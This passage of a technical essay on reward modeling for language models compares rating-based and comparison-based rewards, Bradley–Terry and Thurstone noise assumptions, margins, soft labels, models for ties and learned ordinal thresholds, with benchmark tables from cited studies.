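After the neutral category is removed, the first response ranks higher if the remaining labels are renumbered consecutively, and the second does if they keep their original numbers.

The larger version of WildReward scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores correct answers above stylish ones, while the best of eight other models scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues also converted the difference between two responses' rewards into a probability that the higher-scoring response was better. These probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM, a 2024 model trained on ratings with squared error. However, the models were trained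 on different data, so the ordinal method may not explain WildReward's better results.

### Predicting the whole distribution

A reward model can also predict how the ratings of a response would be distributed. The diffusion reward model of Wang, He and colleagues starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a possible reward. It does this 32 times, and the results approximate a distribution that can have any shape, including one with two peaks.

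They compared it with two models that used the same training data and underlying language model. ArmoRM predicts a single number for each quality, while QRM predicts quantiles, the values below which given shares of the ratings fall. The next table shows their average accuracy over six test scores from five benchmarks, and the average without one of the benchmarks, RMB.

| Output | All six scores | Without RMB |
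|---|---|---|
| Single number (ArmoRM) | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| Quantiles (QRM) | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| Full distribution (diffusion) | 66.2 | 63.9 |

On average, both models that predict a distribution outperform the one that predicts a single number. Diffusion's advantage over quantiles comes entirely from RMB, so the evidence for predicting a distribution is stronger than the evidence for using diffusion to do it.

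The diffusion model's predictions also matched the real spread of HelpSteer2 ratings more closely than a single number did. The model predicted separate clusters of ratings for 63% of the responses with both high and low ratings. But it also did so for 38% of the responses whose ratings differed by at most one point, so it often predicts a division that does not appear in the few raters' scores.

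A training algorithm still needs one number per response. The standard choice is the mean of the draws, which again relies on the distances between categories. The team also tried subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean to penalise contested responses, but this raised the model's accuracy in picking the best of 32 responses only from 57.6% to 57.8%.

*Z-Reward* (2026) describes a similar approach for generated images. Its model predicts a probability for each score, and the reward is the expected score. Most images have only one human score, so the spread of the predicted probabilities reflects the model's uncertainty rather than disagreement among raters.

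### Scores from AI judges

Many developers now ask a language model to rate responses. The model assigns a probability to every possible score before it outputs one. Suppose it gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 1. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 2.8, a difference that is lost if only the most likely score is kept. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main cause of inconsistencies between AI judges' scores and their comparisons of responses.

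*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judges in several settings and found that the expected score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. This is partly because the most likely scores of two responses can tie. When the judges scored single responses from 1 to 9, this happened for 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The expected score picked the better response in about 70% of these ties.

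Using the expected score assumes that scores are equally spaced. The study also included a method without that assumption, which takes the chance that a score drawn for the first response is higher than one drawn for the second and subtracts the chance that it is lower. The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
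|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Expected score | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Chance of a higher score | 87.8% | 78.9% |

The method that uses only the order of the scores did almost as well as the expected score, so nearly all of the improvement came from using the whole distribution and very little from the assumed distances between scores. The drawback of the order-only method is that it compares two responses without giving either one its own reward.

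Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring usually made the expected score less accurate. For Llama, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. After writing an explanation, the judge puts most of the probability on one score, so the distribution contains less information.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that expected scores usually work better than the most likely score, but the best range of scores to offer the judge varied across judges and datasets. If judges measured quality in equal steps, a scale from 1 to 10 would be little more than a finer version of a scale from 1 to 5, and the choice between them should matter less.

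### Adding up several qualities

The HelpSteer2 team uses a weighted sum of ratings, with weights of 0.8 on correctness and 0.45 on coherence, so one point of correctness is worth 1.8 points of coherence at every level of both. In *HelpSteer*'s instructions, a response rated 1 for correctness has some correct elements and a response rated 0 has none. Dropping from 1 to 0 lowers the sum by 0.8, the same as dropping from 4 to 3. The sum also leaves out interactions between the ratings, such as a false answer doing more harm when it is well written.

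How much each quality affects the total depends on both its weight and how much its ratings vary. Correctness has 1.8 times the weight of coherence, and its ratings also vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.27 compared with 0.65. A difference of one standard deviation therefore changes the total by 1.02 for correctness and 0.29 for coherence, a ratio of 3.5. Helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, so a sum that includes both mostly counts the same thing twice.

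*ENCORE* (2025) has an AI judge rate each response on a list of safety rules. It proposes giving less weight to rules whose ratings are more spread out, on the hypothesis that they predict human preferences less well. This method would give the most weight to a rule on which every response gets the same rating, even though such a rule can't help rank responses. *ENCORE* considers constant ratings unlikely from a capable judge, but HelpSteer2's coherence ratings were fairly close to constant.

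Developers may not need the sum. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained one model on all five qualities and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and the five-quality model scored 92.4%.

### Ratings against comparisons

The same study was the first to compare rating-based and comparison-based reward models on matched data. HelpSteer2's raters had scored both responses to each prompt and then said which was better and by how much, from "slightly better" to "much better", so the team could train both kinds of model on the same prompts and responses. The comparison-based models used the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two rewards matters.

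| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, stronger preferences weighted more | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

A further adjustment to the combined model raised its score to 94.1%, the highest on the benchmark at the time. The 0.3-point gap between ratings and weighted comparisons equals about nine of the 2,985 pairs. The team concluded that the format matters little as long as training uses the strength of the preferences.

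Combining the two formats probably helps because each records something the other misses. Five rating categories are too coarse to show some of the differences raters see between responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Unlike comparisons, ratings give each response a level that can be compared across prompts. If the two responses to one prompt earn a 4 and a 3, and the two responses to another earn a 2 and a 1, a model trained on comparisons learns only that the first response was better each time. RewardBench only checks which of two responses to the same prompt gets the higher score, so it cannot detect this advantage or show whether the distances between rewards are right.

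Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the advantage by having reward models pick the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts, as a developer might when choosing training data. Among small models trained on HelpSteer2 pairs, the rating-based model picked responses that were 0.18 points better on the 0-to-4 scale than the Bradley–Terry model's picks, a sizeable gain. For comparison, six larger reward models picked responses averaging 3.20 to 3.33 from a pool averaging 2.83.

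In another experiment, they trained models on HelpSteer ratings with and without each prompt's average. The model trained without the averages ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it picked from the whole pool were 0.12 points worse. A developer who relied on a benchmark like RewardBench, which compares responses to the same prompt, would therefore have chosen the wrong model for picking from the whole pool. The averages help only if a rating of 4 means roughly the same for an easy prompt as for a hard one.

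Researchers now mostly use harder tests than RewardBench, including RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The combined model that scored 94.1% on RewardBench scores 76.7% on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which is about a ninth of its size and was trained only on comparisons, scores 78.2%. These newer tests also compare responses to the same prompt, so they have the same limitation as RewardBench.

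### How common are rating-based rewards in 2026?

Most published reward models learn from comparisons between responses. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, writes that the Bradley–Terry type is the most common and that developers who have ratings usually keep only which response scored higher. This discards how high the ratings were, how far apart they were, and every pair with tied ratings. In early experiments for HelpSteer2-Preference, comparisons derived from ratings produced weaker Bradley–Terry models than comparisons that raters made directly.

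Rating-based models are still used for research and for filtering data. Three of the six main models in the Poolwise experiments were trained on ratings, though all three date from 2024. Newer examples are WildReward, Z-Reward and one version of the diffusion model. That version scored 66.2, close to the 65.8 of another version trained on comparisons.

Ratings of single responses probably come more often from AI judges than from people. Developers use AI judges' scores both to evaluate models and to create training data. It is hard to tell how much the largest companies rely on either kind of rating. The HelpSteer2 team noted in 2024 that most developers of leading models published few details of their preference data.

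## What do reward models trained on comparisons assume?

Most reward models learn from comparisons through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt and *d* is the gap between them, r₁ − r₂, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers the first response as

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

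The expression on the right is the logistic function of the gap, L(*d*). It gives 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for 2 and 95% for 3.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it tries to reduce the loss

−ln L(*d*)

where *d* is now the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response is ahead by 2, and 2.13 when it is behind by 2.

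If three out of four raters choose the same response, the total loss is lowest at a gap of ln 3, or 1.10, where the model predicts a 75% preference. If only one rater judges the pair, or all of them agree, no finite gap is best, because widening it always lowers the loss. The Carlson–Parkin method has the same problem when a category is empty. Reward models end up with finite gaps partly because they score many similar pairs, in some of which raters preferred the other response, and partly because developers stop training early. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the data only once, and *Llama 2* reports that longer training could lead to overfitting.

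### Two latent values with noise

The formula follows from a simple account of how raters choose. Suppose a rater's latent value for each response is its reward plus a random error:

v₁ = r₁ + g₁

v₂ = r₂ + g₂

The rater picks the response with the higher value. Suppose also that the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail. The probability that an error is below *x* is exp(−exp(−*x*)).

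The rater prefers the first response if g₂ is less than *d* + g₁. For a given g₁, the probability of this is exp(−exp(−*d* − g₁)). If we write *t* for exp(−g₁), it becomes exp(−*t*·exp(−*d*)), and *t* itself has the density exp(−*t*) over all positive numbers. Averaging over *t* gives

P = ∫ exp(−*t*) · exp(−*t*·exp(−*d*)) d*t* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar account in 1927, with normal errors. If each error has a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of *s*√2, so

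P = Φ(*d* / (*s*√2))

Thurstone's version is an ordered probit with two categories, and Bradley and Terry's is the corresponding ordered logit. They differ mainly when raters nearly all agree. If we scale both so that a 75% preference means a gap of 1, a 99% preference means a gap of 4.2 in the Bradley–Terry model and 3.4 in Thurstone's. The choice of curve also mattered most for lopsided answers in the Carlson–Parkin method.

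### One size of noise for everything

The assumption about the size of the errors matters more than the assumption about their shape. A more general formula would be P = L(*d*/*s*), where *s* is the size of the errors. The Bradley–Terry model sets *s* to 1 for every prompt, pair and rater.

Suppose raters compare two pairs of responses. The first pair is two nearly identical summaries of an article, and raters have only faint preferences. The second is a blunt reply and a gentle reply to a person going through a divorce. Most raters strongly prefer one of these replies, but they disagree about which is better.

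| | True average gap | Size of noise | Share preferring the first | Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair | 0.4 | 1 | 60% | 0.4 |
| Contested pair | 2.0 | 5 | 60% | 0.4 |

The model gives both pairs the same gap, because the choices determine only the ratio of the average gap to the noise. The same problem arises in a survey with two answers, "up" and "down", where an analyst can find the mean only after assuming the spread. The developer of a reward model makes a stronger assumption than the analyst, because the developer assumes a single spread for jokes, legal advice and computer code, while the analyst assumes one for a single question put to similar firms.

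As a result, reward gaps depend on how much raters agree as well as on how much better one response is. If two responses differ only by a typo, perhaps 98% of raters will prefer the clean one, which gives a gap of 3.9. If one short story is far better than another but tastes in fiction vary, perhaps 65% will prefer it, which gives a gap of 0.6. During training, removing the typo would raise the reward over six times as much as writing the better story.

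Comparing three or more responses to the same prompt partly tests the model. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, both reward gaps are 1 under the model, so 88% should prefer A to C. A very different share would be evidence against the model. HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, so nobody can run this test on it. Even if a dataset passed, some prompts could still have more noise than others, because the test never compares responses across prompts.

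Developers can reduce the problem by discarding contested pairs. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs on which the three most similar ratings were more than two points apart. They also removed the 22% of the sample whose average rating rounded to 0. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. The noise is probably more uniform in the remaining pairs, but the reward model is not trained on the pairs people disagree about most.

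Other researchers change the model. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for what raters know and how well they can judge, so that the noise can differ between raters. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives each response a distribution of quality instead of a single reward. But if raters compare the two responses in a pair only with each other, and say only which is better, no model can distinguish a small gap in quality from a large spread without further assumptions. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues try to infer the strength of a preference from how long raters take to answer and how often they agree, but warn that both signals are noisy. Agreement would also be the same for the two pairs in the table, so it could not distinguish them.

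### Three ways to use the grades

Graded comparisons could distinguish the two pairs, because raters would mostly answer "slightly better" in both directions for the summaries and "much better" in both directions for the replies about divorce. But as with ratings, most developers keep only the direction of the preference. Those who keep the grades have mainly used three methods, all of which replace the words with numbers chosen by hand. The next table shows one set of numbers for each method, as described by Afsharrad and colleagues. The weights come from a scale that had no "negligibly better" grade and whose top grade was "much better".

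| Grade | Margin | Loss weight | Soft label | Gap implied by the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | none | 0.65 | 0.62 |

**Margins.** *Llama 2* subtracts a margin *m* from the gap *d* between the two rewards, making the loss −ln L(*d* − *m*). With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 produces the same loss as a gap of 0 would without the margin, so training pushes the two rewards further apart.

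The margins are thresholds set by hand. L(*d* − *m*) is the probability that the gap plus logistic noise exceeds *m*. In an ordered logit, this is the probability that the rater gives *at least* this grade, not exactly this grade. The difference doesn't matter for "significantly better", because there is no higher grade. For "slightly better", the loss leaves out the upper threshold, so training keeps widening the gap even when "better" or "significantly better" has become the likelier answer. The margin method therefore includes only part of a model of how people answer, and its probabilities do not add up to 100%. For two equally good responses, margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in each direction give the eight possible answers a total probability of 187%.

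Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". They liken this to showing the model the stronger comparisons more often. When all the ratings of a pair have the same grade, the weights do not change the reward gap that minimizes the loss for that pair. They matter when fitting one pair better means fitting another worse.

Suppose a reward model can distinguish the responses in 150 pairs only by their length. Raters called the longer response "much better" in 50 pairs and the shorter one "slightly better" in the other 100. If every pair counts equally, the longer response gets a reward 0.69 lower than the shorter one, since ln(50/100) = −0.69. If each "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better", the longer response gets a reward 0.41 higher, since ln(150/100) = 0.41. These weights are scores set by hand, like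 the codes in the European Commission's weighted balance. Counting each "much better" three times would be correct if three independent raters had given that verdict, but only one did.

**Soft labels.** Here the developer replaces each grade with a probability *p* that the chosen response is better. The loss is

−*p* ln L(*d*) − (1 − *p*) ln L(−*d*)

and it is lowest when L(*d*) equals *p*, so the best gap is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log-odds. The last column of the table gives these gaps. Unlike the other two methods, soft labels aim at a definite gap for each grade and pull the rewards back together if they go past it. The labels fall in equal steps of 0.10, but the implied gaps do not, and the step from "better" to "significantly better" is almost twice as large as the step from "slightly better" to "better".

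A soft label is well justified when it comes from votes. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines it as an estimate of the true probability that people prefer the response, for instance the share of raters who chose it. If seven out of ten raters choose a response, 0.7 is a reasonable label. A grade describes how much better one person finds a response, but the label should be the share of people who prefer it. The raters who see the typing error may all answer "slightly better", which would give a label of 0.75 although 98% of them agree.

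### The same split, six different gaps

The methods also treat close and contested pairs differently. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the first response in both a close pair and a contested pair. For simplicity, suppose also that every rater answers "slightly better" for the close pair and gives the top grade for the contested one, and that the model learns from each answer separately. The next table shows the gap that minimises each loss. The small margins are a second set tested in *Llama 2*, running from 1 for the top grade to 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

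| Method | Close pair | Contested pair |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Loss weights | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Soft labels | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Small margins | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Large margins | 0.73 | 2.32 |

Loss weights leave both pairs with the same gap but make the contested pair count three times as much in training. Large margins separate the pairs most, giving the contested pair a gap of 2.32. A gap that size would normally mean that 91% of raters prefer the first response, but only 60% do. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the reward is for. If it should predict how many people will prefer a response, 0.41 is right for both pairs. If it should measure the average strength of preference, the contested pair should have a larger gap, but the gap's size here depends mostly on the margins someone picked.

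### Do the extra numbers help?

The *Llama 2* team measured how often its helpfulness reward model gave the higher score to the response that the rater had chosen.

| Margins | All pairs | "Significantly better" | "Negligibly better / unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 79.1% | 54.5% |
| Small | 63.0% | 80.4% | 55.0% |
| Large | 62.9% | 80.7% | 54.3% |

The margins improved accuracy slightly, mainly on the clearest pairs. They also pushed the rewards into two clusters, especially when the margins were large. The team warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change. The two sets of margins produce almost the same accuracy, although they imply very different reward gaps for a contested pair. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a developer can hardly use it to choose between them.

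Later results on margins are mixed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which calculated preference strength instead of asking raters for it, found that adding a margin to all the data made the reward model better at predicting preferences. On pairs with strong preferences, margins alone helped only slightly because the differences were already large, but they worked well when combined with soft labels. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished as the amount of data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

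In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, loss weights worked better than margins. On RewardBench, the model trained with weights scored 1.2 points higher than the one trained with margins, which scored no higher than the one trained only on the direction of preference. When all three started from the model trained on helpfulness ratings, margins improved on direction alone by 0.3 points and weights by 1.0.

The advantage mostly disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the same three losses in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The three resulting models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of chatbots on difficult prompts, with a margin of error of about three points.

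Afsharrad and colleagues compared all three ways of using grades in twelve settings, covering every combination of two datasets, three language models and two benchmarks. Weights did best in five, margins in four and soft labels in three. If one set of numbers described raters well, it would probably do best more consistently. They propose learning the thresholds from the data instead.

### When an average grade equals a share of votes

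Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, try to justify soft labels more rigorously. They code "worse" as 0, "same" as 0.5 and "better" as 1, and a five-point scale adds 0.25 for "slightly worse" and 0.75 for "slightly better". They then assume that the average code for a pair, across everyone who might have rated it, equals the share of people who prefer the first response. This assumption, which they call marginal unbiasedness, allows individual raters to be far off as long as the average is right.

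With three answers, the average code is U + S/2, the formula for a purchasing managers' index. With five, it is the weighted balance rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The condition therefore ties a familiar index to the result of a vote between the two responses.

Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. On the three-point scale, the condition holds if 60% of raters answer "better" and 40% "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It also holds if 80% answer "better" and 20% "worse". Liu and colleagues prove that for any scale and any true share, some set of answers meets the condition. The condition is therefore consistent, but raters' actual answers may not meet it.

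The evidence in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that raters' errors cancel out is an analogy to the "wisdom of the crowd". In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. But the competitors guessed in pounds, so nobody had to decide what number a phrase stood for. The errors that matter for ordinal ratings come from that decision, and they can go the same way for everyone, in which case averaging doesn't remove them.

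For plain choices, the condition proposed by Liu and colleagues is equivalent to what developers already assume, because the average code is the share of raters who picked the first response. For grades it is much stricter, though Liu and colleagues argue that it is no stricter than the assumption about plain choices. If everyone prefers the response without the typing error, the condition requires an average code of 1, and since no code is higher than 1, every rater has to answer "better". The condition therefore rules out everybody finding a response slightly better.

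The proposed remedy is to tell raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the words a numerical meaning, but it asks raters to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own. Even accurate predictions would be rounded to the nearest category. If 60% of people prefer a response and every rater knows it, they would all answer "same", and the average code would be 0.5. To get an average of 0.6, two fifths of the raters would have to answer "slightly better" instead.

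If the condition does hold, every scale would lead to the same reward model given unlimited data, because the soft-label loss depends on the codes only through their average. With limited data, finer scales help because their answers contain less random variation. When 80% of people prefer a response, plain choices have a variance of 0.16, while the mixture of 60% "better" and 40% "same" has a variance of 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a type of model can fit random noise. This complexity is never higher with graded answers than with plain choices, and never lower than it would be if raters could report the true share. The theorem does not establish the size of the gain, which could be zero.

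In the experiments, reward models trained on finer answers performed better, both on data like the training data and on different data. Liu and colleagues generated the answers with an existing reward model, so the results show what finer scales can achieve under favourable conditions but provide little evidence about human raters. Including a certain proportion of ties also improved the models. Many developers discard ties because the plain Bradley–Terry loss doesn't allow for them, but coding a tie as 0.5 trains the model to give both responses the same reward. Like a balance of zero, this code doesn't distinguish ties from an even split between "better" and "worse", which also averages 0.5.

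### Two kinds of unbiasedness

Economists use the same word for the assumption that sets λ in the Carlson–Parkin method, but their version averages expectations over many periods and compares them with official figures, so respondents can be wrong in any one period. The version by Liu and colleagues averages over raters and has to hold for every pair separately. It compares the answers with other people's opinions rather than with outside facts.

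The two assumptions also serve different purposes. In the survey method, λ is unknown and the assumption determines it. Liu and colleagues have already given the five answers equally spaced codes, so they have nothing left to determine, and they assume those codes are correct. In this respect their assumption is closer to those behind the balance.

A wrong λ multiplies every estimate by the same factor, so the months stay in the same order as long as its sign is right. Wrong codes, however, can distort some pairs more than others. If everyone answers "slightly better" about the typing error, the average code is 0.75 and the implied gap is 1.10. If 80% of raters answer "better" about another pair and 20% answer "worse", the average is 0.80 and the gap is 1.39. The second pair gets the larger gap even though raters are unanimous about the first.

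Marginal unbiasedness is easier to test than the assumption of the Carlson–Parkin method. That method uses the official figures to set λ, so economists cannot also use them to test the assumption. A developer could ask one group of raters to grade a few hundred pairs of responses and a second group to choose between the responses in each pair, then compare the average codes with the vote shares.

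## Where does "about the same" end and "better" begin?

Coding a tie as 0.5 counts it as half a vote for each response. The survey methods instead use the share of "same" answers to help locate the indifference band. Many datasets of AI comparisons have no "same" option. Wang and colleagues left it out of HelpSteer2-Preference to discourage "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make raters look harder for small differences.

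Where judges can declare a tie, the instructions partly decide how wide the "about the same" band is. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) has an AI model compare two videos of a robot doing the same task, and allows a tie only if both "genuinely show the same level of task completion", so that most labels still put one video first. Websites where the public compares chatbots offer a draw with no such condition. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that users chose a draw in 30–40% of comparisons.

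### Dropping ties, splitting them or modelling them

Statisticians studied ties long before chatbots existed. As *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) recounts, Glenn and David added a threshold to Thurstone's model in 1960, and Rao and Kupper did the same for the Bradley–Terry model in 1967. If *d* is the reward gap and the indifference band runs from −λ to λ, the Rao–Kupper model is

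P(better) = L(*d* − λ)

P(worse) = L(−*d* − λ)

P(same) = 1 − P(better) − P(worse)

The Rao–Kupper model is an ordered logit with three possible answers. It has the same form as the Carlson–Parkin model, but with a logistic curve. Rao and Kupper estimated the threshold λ after fixing the spread, whereas Carlson and Parkin fixed λ and solved for the spread. If equally good responses tie half the time, λ is ln 3, or about 1.10.

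In 1970 Davidson proposed a model without a threshold. The three answers have the weights

better: exp(*d*/2)  same: ν  worse: exp(−*d*/2)

and the probability of each answer is its weight divided by the sum of all three. The ratio of "better" to "worse" is always exp(*d*), as in the Bradley–Terry model, however common ties are. In both models ties become rarer as the gap grows, but at different speeds. If equally good responses tie half the time, a gap of 3 still produces 30% ties in Davidson's model and only 11% in Rao and Kupper's.

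Most developers of reward models drop the ties or count each one as half a win for each response, instead of using either method. The next table shows the gap a Bradley–Terry model would then learn, again assuming that equally good responses tie half the time.

| How people really answer | True gap | Ties dropped | Ties counted as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Rao–Kupper | 3 | 3.98 | 2.54 |
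| Davidson | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Davidson | 3 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

Dropping ties doesn't distort the reward gaps if Davidson's model is right, because the remaining answers keep the correct ratio of wins to losses, but it exaggerates the gaps if Rao and Kupper's model is right. Counting each tie as half a win for each response makes the gaps too small under either model.

Dropping ties can also waste a lot of data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares answers to legal questions by a fixed set of rules, discards the ties, and keeps 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses an AI judge that must pick a winner. The judge compares each pair in both orders, so a tie occurs only when its two verdicts conflict. The method leaves tied responses out of training instead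 of giving them a reward of zero.

A fourth option is to make raters choose, as HelpSteer2-Preference did. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that this shrinks the gaps as much as counting each tie as half a win, if raters follow the Rao–Kupper model and pick at random when they would otherwise have called a tie. In the example above, small gaps shrink by 25% and large ones by about 0.5 in absolute terms. They propose adding a margin-like term to the loss to correct this.

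The result depends on raters inside the band picking at random. They may instead lean slightly one way and report that lean when forced to choose. The share preferring the first response is then L(*d*), and the plain Bradley–Terry model gives the right gap with no correction. HelpSteer2's raters seem to have had such leanings, since they often agreed on which of two responses they preferred even when they had given both the same helpfulness rating. Liu, Ge and Zhu could not check the assumption on human answers because they had no suitable dataset with ties. In their experiments, language models labelled the ties, and the tie model consistently beat the plain one.

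### Training on ties

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how ties affect direct preference optimization. For translation, the researchers had a language model write 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst versions made a clear pair, and the two versions with the closest scores made a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary training, with the slightly higher-scoring version as the winner, made the translations worse. With the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model instead, translation quality did not drop, and the trained model stayed closer to the model it started from.

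The model also learned to recognize ties from the ties in its training data. The next table covers held-out Chinese-to-English translations, using a Rao–Kupper rule to classify each score gap as a win or a tie.

| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Ties recognised | Average gap, clear pairs | Spread of gaps, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 87% | 33% | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Clear and tied pairs, Rao–Kupper | 75% | 72% | 2.9 | 1.3 |

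The model trained on clear pairs gave large gaps to many pairs of nearly equal quality, sometimes favoring one version and sometimes the other. Because its gaps are larger everywhere, a fair comparison divides the spread of gaps on tied pairs by the average gap on clear pairs. This ratio falls from 1.6 to 0.4, so the improvement is not just a change of scale. But an automatic score determined which pairs were ties, and people might put the boundary elsewhere. *TODO* (2024) also builds on Rao and Kupper's work to train language models on three possible answers.

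*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests the same ability in reward models with 102 prompts that have several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, with a larger gap between the two groups than among the correct answers. This measure doesn't depend on the unit of the reward. The model with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2 on these prompts, and nine of the other 20 leading models did better. Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure this ability because they always have one right answer.

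### One band or many?

Both tie models assume that ties depend on the gap and on one constant. Tang and colleagues found that for chatbots, ties depend more on the question. In about 106,000 comparisons between 55 language models, models with similar ratings tied only slightly more often than models with very different ratings. In a sample of 3,000, ties were 37% more likely than usual on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. Leaving the ratings unchanged after ties improved predictions of later results, including ties, by 0.5% to 3% on average across four rating systems.

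A strong and a weak chatbot may both name the capital of France correctly, so a draw on that question is misleading about how the chatbots compare. This is a good reason to ignore draws when ranking chatbots, but a weaker one when training a reward model, because a reward model scores responses, and the draw describes those accurately.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, also found that one constant was not enough. On Chatbot Arena data, the standard Rao–Kupper and Davidson models misfitted the number of ties by more than 10%. The researchers then let the band differ between pairs of chatbots, with each chatbot contributing to the width. This cut the error to about a hundredth. The new version has many more parameters, so it was certain to fit somewhat better, but such a large improvement suggests that the width of the band really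 varies. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, the fitted values corresponding to Davidson's ν range over two orders of magnitude.

### Learning every threshold from the data

With graded comparisons, a developer has to place the boundaries between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as well as the edges of the band. Afsharrad and colleagues estimate all of them instead of setting margins or soft labels by hand. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 have seven levels, from −3 to +3, so there are six thresholds. The probability of a level is

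P(level) = L(upper threshold − *d*) − L(lower threshold − *d*)

For example, suppose the thresholds are at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the gap is 1. Then "slightly better" has a probability of L(0.5) − L(−0.5), or 24%, and "equal" and "better" each have a probability of 20%. The seven probabilities add up to 100%, unlike those of the margin method.

Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together to make the observed levels as probable as possible. In this example, the label "slightly better" is most probable when the gap is 1, halfway between the two nearest thresholds. A larger gap would make "better" or "much better" too likely, so training reduces it.

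Afsharrad and colleagues also tried an all-threshold loss, which does not use the probability of each level. It sums a penalty for every threshold, which is small if the gap is well on the correct side and large if it is on the wrong side. For the label "slightly better", the total penalty is 1.46 for a gap of 1 and 3.46 for a gap of −1, which is on the wrong side of two thresholds. The formula printed in the paper gives "equal" and "slightly better" the same penalties when the first response is the better one, which looks like a mistake in numbering the thresholds. If the code contains the same mistake, the method's results are probably too low.

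Raters for these datasets could not choose "equal", so the two innermost thresholds show how evenly the raters had to split for their average to round to 0, not how small a difference an individual rater would ignore.

### Why perfect sorting makes the scale explode

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a reward model puts every training pair between the correct two thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as that number grows, so there is no best solution. In the example with a gap of 1 and thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, the probability of "slightly better" rises from 24% to 46% if all three values are doubled, and to 99% if they are multiplied by ten.

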